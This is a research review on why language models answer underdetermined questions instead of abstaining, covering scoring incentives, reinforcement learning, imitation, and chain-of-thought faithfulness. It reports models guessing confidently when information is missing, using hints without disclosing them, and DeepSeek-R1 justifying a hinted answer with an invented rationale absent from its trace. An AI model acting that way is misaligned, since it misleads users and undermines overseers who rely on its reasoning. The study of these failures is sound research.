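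Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, compared the two kinds of abstention on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. One version included the correct answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions had the option "I abstain from answering".

| Test | Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when an answer was available |
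|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 4.2% |
| Satellite images | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 38.8% |
| Satellite images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 0.0% |
| Arctic research | ChatGPT Astra | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| Arctic research | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.9% | 36.1% |
| Arctic research | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(For the satellite images, the last column covers only questions that ask the model to recognise something. GPT-6 Astra abstained on just 0.7% of those it could settle by calculation.)

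The two Claude Opus 5.5 figures are close to ideal, although 12 questions is a small sample. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score looks less impressive next to its 38.8%, especially because the GPT models that abstained most on recognition questions usually did so without looking at an image.

In the Arctic test, removing the correct option raised abstention by just 5 percentage points on average across eight models, and the change was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But the questions aren't underdetermined, because each still has an answer in the research literature. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that it is missing from the list, so its best policy may be to abstain whether or not the correct option is listed. Also, language models wrote and checked the questions, and no experts reviewed them.

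A model's error rate can vary widely between tests that remove the correct answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option about 90% of the time when the Arctic test offered no right one. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), it gave a false answer to 17% of the altered questions on a reading comprehension set, 38% on a graduate-level science set and 54% on a medical set.

### Medical questions

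Afrasyab (2026) tests a case closer to a missing premise in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four models replied, and a judge model from each of their four developers decided whether each reply acknowledged the gap or answered confidently as if nothing were missing. When judged only by the other three developers' models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered confidently 8% of the time, Grok 4.3 21%, GPT-5.5 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge of its own replies, its rate was 14%.

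Human raters approved fewer replies. In a sample of 50, two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%. But some of the shortened messages didn't call for caution, as Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 different messages behind that sample were still answerable. Most of the cuts also fell in the middle of a word, which gives the model an obvious clue that something is missing.

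He also ran a multiple-choice test in which he removed the patient's case, left only the final question and its options, and added a "not enough information" option. The prompt said that such an option might be the best choice. On 300 questions, the models still picked a medical answer 9% to 22% of the time. On a second set, that rate was 86% to 92%, but those questions were short enough to answer without the deleted text, so the high rate reflects a faulty test.

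Small changes to the set-up can change these rates a lot. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained on more than half of clinical cases with no correct option when the choice to abstain was worded one way, and on 25% when it was worded "I don't know". In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which asks about facts that a patient's record doesn't contain, a Claude Haiku model abstained on 90.7% of questions when it had the full record and on none when it had no record. Newer models aren't always more cautious. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models an "insufficient information" option on medical questions whose correct answer was unavailable, and GPT-5 chose it in 19.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

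More caution usually has a drawback. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) revealed psychiatric cases to models a piece at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that often diagnosed too early, while the models that waited also tended to withhold a diagnosis once they had enough evidence.

Models also differ in what they do when evidence is incomplete. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave a Qwen, a Gemini and a GPT model the same 200 partial sets of clinical evidence and let each make a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. All three chose the same action in only 63 cases.

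## Why a model answers after noticing that information is missing

DeepSeek-R1 wrote several times that the problem about Kyle's book gave no discount, then answered $26. Researchers have proposed several explanations for answers like this, and more than one could be true. The way developers score models might create a habit of answering, imitation might spread the habit to other models, and a long trace might strengthen it. Liu and colleagues found that interrupted models have little confidence in "I don't know", but this doesn't show which explanations are right, because the low confidence also needs explaining.

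### Scoring that never pays for abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because guessing earns points. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

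Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

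*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, shows how the scoring rule can change which system looks better. The team gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated the test with a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The last two columns give the score when one point is deducted for each error.

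| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when the scoring penalized errors. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would always reject the one with the check.

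The models also abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty for wrong answers, and stating the one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still weren't cautious enough when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

All of these questions have answers, so the results are limited evidence about how models handle missing premises. Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave some underdetermined questions out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, an error that can't be detected from the prompt and response alone. The scoring argument can explain a habit of guessing that models form on complete questions, where a guess always has some chance of being right. Experiments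 are needed to determine whether models carry that habit over to questions without an answer.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Song and colleagues ran such an experiment, using reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise, applied during training.

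The standard training run didn't include any deliberately damaged problems, but the models still abstained on them less often afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP, the set of simple word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. After training, the other three models abstained on at most 1% of those problems.

In another run, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones from SUM and rewarded only "I don't know" as the answer to these. The table compares the models after each kind of training, with the standard run's result first in each cell.

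| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SUM | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably stop models from abstaining. Much depends on whether training ever rewards abstention. The smallest model needed more damaged problems than the others, and its abstention rate reached about 90% only when they made up 30% of the training set. The change also hurt performance, particularly on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems.

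These results don't show whether the models stopped noticing missing information or stopped acting on it, because Song and colleagues didn't measure detection in the traces. Their strict "I don't know" rule would also make a model that switched to "cannot be determined" seem to have stopped abstaining. The mixed training raised abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable factual questions to 94% and 99% for the two larger Qwen models, but it may also have made them abstain on answerable factual questions. The tests couldn't show this because all their answerable questions were maths problems.

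Gu and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning raised both detection and abstention, but models still detected missing information clearly more often than they abstained. Reward can therefore change both steps without making a model abstain every time it notices that information is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues could examine the stages of training separately because they tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check. Each table cell gives recall (how often the model abstained when it should have), followed by accuracy on answerable questions.

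| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| Preference tuning | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.79 |

On average, reinforcement learning lowered recall by only one or two points, much less than in Song and colleagues' experiment. But on questions with missing context, which are the closest to missing premises, the smaller Tülu model abstained less after training than the base model did. Its abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses covered few questions of this kind.

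The Tülu averages may also be flattering, because the training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that contributes test questions to the benchmark.

### Learning the habit by imitation

The best-known figure from Kirichenko and colleagues is an average drop of 24% in abstention after training for reasoning. It is the average percentage-point drop for two models, each compared with the ordinary chat model it was built from. Abstention recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for the version trained on R1's outputs, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1. The relative drops were 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points.

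Both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so the comparison is better evidence about imitation than about reinforcement learning, though people often cite it as evidence against the latter. The model they imitated may still have got the habit from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. No version of o1 from before that training is public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its recall fell.

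Kirichenko and colleagues may also have encouraged s1.1 to give definite answers by adding the words "Final Answer:" after its traces to make it conclude. But Fan and colleagues found large differences between s1.1 and its parent too. On GSM8K problems with one number removed, the parent abstained on 44.0% and s1.1 on 16.0%. On problems whose question belonged to a different story, the rates were 98.3% and 57.0%. The two models abstained equally often, at 15.4%, only on the damaged competition problems.

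Fan and colleagues also deliberately trained the habit into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, using 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. They then tested it on GSM8K problems, which look quite different. The model abstained less often on incomplete problems and wrote much longer responses to both incomplete and complete ones. Its responses to the two kinds of problem had been about equally long before the training, but afterwards those to the incomplete problems were longer.

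R1 abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so if the 50 training responses were typical, about 47 of them showed a model answering a question that has no definite answer. Qwen may have learned to do this directly from those examples, not as a side effect of learning R1's way of reasoning. Training another copy of Qwen on 50 of R1's responses to complete problems would be a useful control.

The results for s1.1 partly fill this gap, since it was trained on solutions to ordinary hard problems. They suggest that imitating long solutions that always end in an answer can be enough to make a model less likely to abstain.

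Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit starts in reinforcement learning that doesn't limit response length enough, then spreads through imitation. Their experiment supports the claim about imitation. Weak length limits are a less convincing explanation for low abstention, since o1 also wrote more on problems with missing information but abstained more often than any other reasoning model they tested.

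### Longer traces and commitment to an answer

The trace could also make an answer more likely, whatever the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by stopping s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Accuracy on answerable questions improved as the limit rose, but abstention on unanswerable ones didn't improve on the GSM8K variant and got worse on UMWP. The model was the same at every limit, so training can't explain the difference between short and long traces.

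The Llama model trained on R1's outputs behaved similarly on graduate-level science and harder maths. On the two sets of simple word problems, it often finished in under 512 tokens, so raising the token limit changed little.

OpenAI lets users set o1's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The table gives o1's abstention recall at each level on tests from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the context.

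| Reasoning effort | Graduate-level science | GSM8K | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

More reasoning effort had almost no effect on o1's abstention on GSM8K and a slight negative effect on harder maths. On science questions, o1 did best at medium effort. So longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce abstention, at least in this model.

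The s1.1 result may also have a simpler explanation. A model that has to stop after 512 tokens may abstain because it hasn't finished reasoning, not because it has detected missing information. If so, short limits would also make it abstain more often on answerable questions.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, propose a mechanism that would make long traces harder to abandon. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A model generates each word based on everything before it, including its own trace. Once the trace has settled on "3 inches", the model is very likely to give that answer, even if the object is 2 inches long. They call this implicit answer conditioning, and found that reasoning raised the probability of right and wrong answers alike.

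As a result, an answer's probability is a weaker indicator of whether the answer is correct. Welch and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 when the probabilities rank every right answer above every wrong one and 0 when the ranking is random. For one Qwen model on questions about everyday images, the score fell from 0.498 without reasoning to 0.141 with it.

They then replaced every mention of the predicted answer in the trace with a mask and recalculated the answer's probability. The score recovered to 0.475, but reached only 0.210 when they masked the same number of random words instead. Most of the damage on those questions therefore came from the trace repeating the answer. Trace length doesn't explain the damage, because longer traces went with lower confidence. Masking was less informative on visual maths problems, where removing random words made the ranking much worse,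 probably because the reasoning no longer made sense.

The basic mechanism should also apply to text-only models, since they condition each word on what they have already written, but how much it matters there is less certain. Welch and colleagues cite text-only research in which slow, step-by-step reasoning made models' self-reported confidence more accurate. In their own tests, reasoning systematically inflated word probabilities but not self-reported confidence. They didn't test underdetermined questions or measure how often models abstained.

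Commitment to the trace could strengthen a guess, but something else has to make the model start guessing. A trace that repeatedly concluded "the length of a sprint is missing" should make abstention more probable in the same way. In its trace about Kyle's book, R1 mentioned the missing discount early, but its last conclusion was $26.

### A charitable reading of the question

A model may assume that a question was intended to have an answer, as pupils often do when they find a gap in a homework problem. People guess more in exams than in everyday life, and Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always being "in exam mode". R1's speculation that the problem about Kyle might be a trick fits this description. Gu and colleagues' models also abstained far more often when the prompt told them to check for missing information, which we would expect if they treated the question as sound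 by default.

This explanation is compatible with the scoring argument. Training on thousands of problems that all have answers would teach a model to expect one.

Making an assumption is often helpful. If someone asks how far James runs in a week without giving the length of his sprints, "900 metres, if each sprint is 100 metres" gives a rough idea and makes the assumption easy to correct. This works because the assumption is plausible and visible, and a mistake would do little harm. A formula is better if the user knows the length but didn't think to mention it.

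Assuming a missing value is riskier when a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. If the model assumes the dog weighs 20 kilograms, it will recommend 100 mg, but a 5-kilogram dog should get 25 mg. Stating the assumption would help, but an owner in a hurry might read only the dose. It would be safer to reply "5 mg for each kilogram the dog weighs" or to ask for the weight.

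An unstated assumption misleads because the answer looks as if it follows from the question. In an example from Song and colleagues, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The damaged version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. Given this version, a model with standard training wrote in its trace that there were 18 numbers, without marking this as an assumption, and answered 37.

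That answer fits the damaged question, because the numbers could run from 27 to 44. But they could also run from 1 to 69, as in the original, which would make the missing number 7. A charitable reader would more naturally assume the list starts at 1. The model seems to have chosen an assumption that made the equations easy to solve rather than the one the author most likely intended.

How a test is scored affects how much of this behaviour is visible. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge can count an answer as an abstention if it includes a clear enough caveat, so a model that always wrote "assuming 100-metre sprints" could do well on their benchmark. The reasoning models' low recall suggests that they often gave no adequate caveat, and reading a question charitably doesn't by itself justify leaving one out.

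### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most existing experiments measure only how often models abstain. To explain why models answer after noticing that information is missing, researchers would also need to record whether the model identifies the gap in each trace, and compare abstention rates among the traces where it does. The following experiments could then help separate the explanations.

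| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Train copies of one model by reinforcement learning on the same complete problems, giving each copy different credit for "I don't know" | Copies with more credit act on more of the gaps they detect, although they never trained on a damaged problem |
| Imitation | Train copies on R1's solutions to complete problems, on its answers to damaged ones, and on traces that end by asking for the missing fact | The copies differ in how they respond to gaps they detect, in line with the endings they saw |
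| Commitment to the trace | Take traces that detect a gap, mask the candidate answers in some and an equal number of other words in the rest, then ask for a final answer | Masking the candidate answers raises abstention more |
| Charitable reading | Present the same text as an exam question or as a message from a runner planning a week's training | The model abstains or asks more often when the message comes from the runner |

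The experiments on commitment and charitable reading require no training, so they would take little compute to run on existing open models. The masking test would need complete problems as a control, because removing an answer from a trace could make a model abstain on those too. The framing test would need problems with different kinds of gap. Common knowledge fixes the number of days in a week, but not the length of James's sprints. If changing the speaker affected only problems like the one about sprints, the model would be distinguishing safe assumptions from guesses.

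A framing effect would not show where the expectation of an answer came from. Running the framing test on each copy from the scoring experiment could help show this. If the copies that earned no credit for "I don't know" were also the ones that treated the runner's message like an exam question, the scoring would have at least partly caused the charitable reading.

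## Whether written doubt reflects what drives the answer

DeepSeek-R1 remarked that the discount was missing from the problem about Kyle's book, but still answered $26. If it remembered the discount from the original problem, its trace also leaves out the memory that produced the answer.

Most research on faithfulness is about influences that the trace leaves out, because researchers can create them on purpose.

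### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test whether a trace reflects what drives the answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model would choose A without the hint but chooses C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that cues in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models could still reach the right answer after their written reasoning was cut short, corrupted or paraphrased. Both studies predate the current kind of reasoning model.

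In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often used a hint without mentioning it, and they mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found more encouraging results. R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of relevant cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

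These rates depend on which hints researchers use and what they count as mentioning one. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) cites his own earlier finding that the choice of classifier alone can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

### Hints that reach the trace but not the answer

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint. In the 10,506 responses that chose the hinted option, he searched the trace and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

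| Where the keywords appear | Responses | Share of all 10,506 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all responses that followed a hint. Of the 9,222 responses whose trace mentioned the hint, 63.1% left it out of the final answer.

The rate at which models mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, with R1 near the bottom at 23.7%. The rate also depended on the type of hint. When a professor supposedly favoured an option, models mentioned this in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time. They were less likely to mention in the answer a hint that came from "unauthorized access" to an answer key, which appeared only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

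Much of this difference between trace and answer comes from very short answers. Most commonly, the model reasons at length in the trace, accepts the hint there, and then answers with just a letter, which omits the hint along with all the other reasoning. Young also found answers with invented reasons. In one trace, R1 wrote that diabetes promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then followed the hint to option D and justified that choice to the user with a theory about diluted urine that appears nowhere in the trace.

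The keyword search is crude because it counts words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens, and it misses paraphrases. Young also counted every response that chose the hinted wrong option as influenced, but a model might have made some of those mistakes without a hint, so some of the 11.8% may have had no influence to report. His rates for responses that did and didn't hit the length limit imply an overall trace-only rate of about 49%, not 55.4%, so they must describe a different set of responses or contain an error.

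Even so, answers clearly omit a lot that traces contain, as R1's answer about Kyle's book did.

### Why hints are only indirect evidence

Researchers know which answer a hint favours, whereas removing a premise doesn't favour any particular answer. A hint test reveals a failure when the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't include the reason for the change. When a premise is missing, the more puzzling failure is that the problem is noted in the trace but the answer stays the same. A model's traces could include every hint that changed its answers, and the model could still answer as if it had never noted that information was missing.

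Hint experiments are more relevant to how a model fills the gap. Suppose a user mentions that a neighbour runs 80-metre sprints, then asks how far James runs in a week if he does three sprints three times a week, without saying how long James's sprints are. If the model answers 720 metres (3 × 3 × 80), the mention of the neighbour probably influenced it, and researchers could check whether the trace mentions this influence. They would need to compare the answer with the one the model gives when the neighbour is left out.

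A trace may also leave out a simple influence because the model can use it without writing it down. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating a trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, not as a full account of the model's reasoning. On this view, a trace that doesn't mention the missing sprint length is weak evidence that the model failed to notice the gap, since noticing it takes no intermediate steps. The omission would be stronger evidence on a competition problem whose gap only becomes visible after several steps.

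Researchers have also found unfaithful traces without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports misleading traces on naturally worded questions, though they were rare. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes traces that omit important parts of a decision without giving a false reason.

That kind of silence is common in final answers to underdetermined questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models tried to answer 471 prompts that didn't specify what they referred to, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing context. The count excludes responses that asked for clarification and relied on matching set phrases, so it may have missed some caveats. Wrong answers to these prompts also contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete prompts (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could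 be due to chance). The results cover only answers, so the models may have recognised some of the gaps without telling the user.

### Whether doubt in the trace predicts mistakes

If written doubt reflects something real, models should make more mistakes where they express it. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, tested this on biographies written by models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Xu split each trace into sentences, removed those about planning, and had a judge label the rest as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Xu then broke the traces and biographies into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

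Facts that the models stated with high certainty in the trace were more likely to be correct and to appear in the biography. But the models included doubtful facts only slightly less often. Doubt matched factual errors only "to some degree", and only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and gives no figures, so the strength of the relationship is unknown.

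The models were better at checking a fact when they were given it alone than when they were also given the full trace, which suggests that a trace can mislead the model that wrote it. A small separate classifier did best when given the fact and only the trace sentences that supported it.

Training can make written doubt informative. In *It's All Training* (2026), models learned from artificial traces that marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. In three of the four models, factual precision was lower when uncertainty markers dominated the trace (0.41 versus 0.50 in one model and 0.40 versus 0.44 in another). The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, scored 0.17 either way. The comparison is between topics, so the models may have learned which topics are obscure without learning which of their claims are wrong.

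Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave 270 factual and maths questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, and asked it for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They controlled the length of the trace by cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait" to make the model continue.

Stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones without a reasoning trace (AUROC 0.56), but did so much better after a few hundred tokens of reasoning (0.80). On factual questions, confidence became more informative even though accuracy didn't improve, so better answers can't explain the whole gain.

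Podolak and Verma then gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and used its uncertainty about what the first model would answer as a confidence score. With the longest traces, this score predicted errors almost as well as the first model's own confidence (0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that the model has no hidden measure of uncertainty that it can read directly, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

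The second model didn't recover the same confidence, though. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which questions were doubtful. GPT-4o-mini might also have used its own knowledge of the subject. The result shows that a trace contains enough evidence to predict errors about equally well, but it doesn't rule out further information in the activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could partly predict a model's success on factual questions from its activations before it wrote anything.

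*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions, using documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Some prompts presented the document after the model had already answered, and others included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

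The written reasoning was almost as similar between these opposite decisions (0.784 on average) as between matching ones (0.817), compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki in both explanations as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

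Jeripity Venkata concludes that monitors should read expressions of confidence rather than the argument. But his similarity measure compares whole passages, which consist mostly of facts about the person. A short sentence such as "this contradicts what I know" would barely affect the similarity score, although it might determine the answer. The same is true of "no sprint length is given" in a long trace about James.

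The evidence that stated confidence reflects prior knowledge is also weak. On obscure subjects, the models' confidence ratings from 1 to 5 had a correlation of 0.134 with whether they had known the fact beforehand, which explains about 2% of the variation. In most of the models, however, lower confidence predicted that the model would follow the document.

All of these studies concern doubt about facts or answers, and most of their questions have a correct answer. Such doubt could predict errors even if remarks about missing information had no effect on abstention.

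### Whether the answer is settled before the trace

Written doubt can't have much influence if the model has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its trace. The first was a probe that combined the activations from all the tokens so far. The second was to stop the trace and make the model answer. The third was a separate language model that read the text and reported whether the trace had indicated an answer yet.

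Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, and on harder graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text reader could. On the science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

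A probe can predict a model's answer early in the trace even if the model hasn't committed to that answer. If a question is easy, the model can answer immediately when its reasoning is stopped, and the probe can predict that answer because it is nearly always the same. The model might still change its answer if it found a problem later in the trace.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task. Its probes read the activations of five small models before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social situations, but only 0.688 to 0.878 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most.

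Boppana and colleagues also tested whether apparent doubt was genuine. They had a language model label reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in R1's MMLU traces. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of the 522 traces. Those traces had 0.020 labelled moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

The difference suggests that the doubt partly reflects the model's internal state. But these rates don't fully support the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, since the most confident traces still had nearly half as many per step. The timing was also inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before one, and the pattern changed with the analysis settings.

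None of these questions allowed the model to abstain. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice closer to abstention, in which Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak or stay silent at some point in a group conversation. Before the trace, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than a classifier that used only the conversation's text (0.631). After the trace, the probe reached 0.976. The late probe could be detecting the decision from the trace's words, but the low early score is good evidence that the model hadn't yet decided.

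A choice about whether to act can therefore form during the trace. We don't know whether the same is true of answers to underdetermined questions, and it may depend on how obvious it is that information is missing. If a model is already likely to answer 900 metres before it writes its first sentence about James, a later remark about the missing length has to shift the model further to change its answer.

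### Changing the trace to see what happens

Comparing traces can't establish that written doubt causes a model to abstain. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions about videos, reasoning models expressed doubt in 17 to 24% of their traces. Reasoning raised Gemini Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Qwen3-VL often answered despite the doubt in its traces, and it made up answers more often than its version without reasoning did. Gemini's written doubt may have led it to abstain, or both may have come from the same internal signal.

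Researchers have to edit the trace to separate these possibilities. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected traces from nine models on maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at one of five points and changed it in one of seven ways, which included adding a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or a wrong step, and paraphrasing the trace so far. Each model then continued from each of its own altered traces eight times.

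The models usually recovered, often after writing something like "wait, that's not right". To measure such doubt, von Recum and colleagues had a classifier label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. On 400 sentences, half of them doubtful, its labels closely matched the majority label of four human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.87). In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. Every model could solve these problems, so this is also a baseline for how much doubt to expect when a question isn't missing information.

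Doubt rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that went on to reach the right answer contained slightly more doubt. Paraphrasing instead reduced doubt to 6.8% of sentences in the rewritten part, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences that followed. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy.

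This is suggestive, but another model wrote the paraphrases, and they changed much more than the amount of doubt. In a more direct experiment, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after a change to the trace. Recovery on logic problems usually improved, mostly by a few percentage points. The largest average gain was 20.5 points, when an unrelated line of reasoning had replaced a step near the start of the trace. Written doubt can therefore affect what a model does next. In these experiments it led the model to check its working. On an underdetermined question, the same doubt might also make the model look harder for an answer.

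Other work finds that many steps have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal contribution to the answer, and more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on competition maths scored close to zero. But a step can score low even when its content matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single important step often made little difference because the model could recover the answer from the others. R1 noted the missing discount several times, so deleting one mention would probably change little.

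Two studies instead intervene on uncertainty inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal confidence helps control whether models abstain when they don't write a reasoning trace, but leaves open whether this holds for models that reason in text. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers strengthened 20 internal features that lead a model to write words such as "might" and "could". This turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", so hedging and abstention may share a mechanism. But they tested this only on questions the model had got wrong, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the change would have replaced.

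### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether a model abstains because its reasoning trace says the question is missing a necessary fact. The experiment would use pairs of questions that differ only in whether they include that fact. Researchers would add the sentence noting the missing fact to a trace or remove it, have the model continue from the edited trace many times, and count how often it abstains.

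| Question | Edit to the trace | What a change in abstention would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint length missing | Delete "no sprint length is given" and any repeats | A fall means that the remark contributes to abstention |
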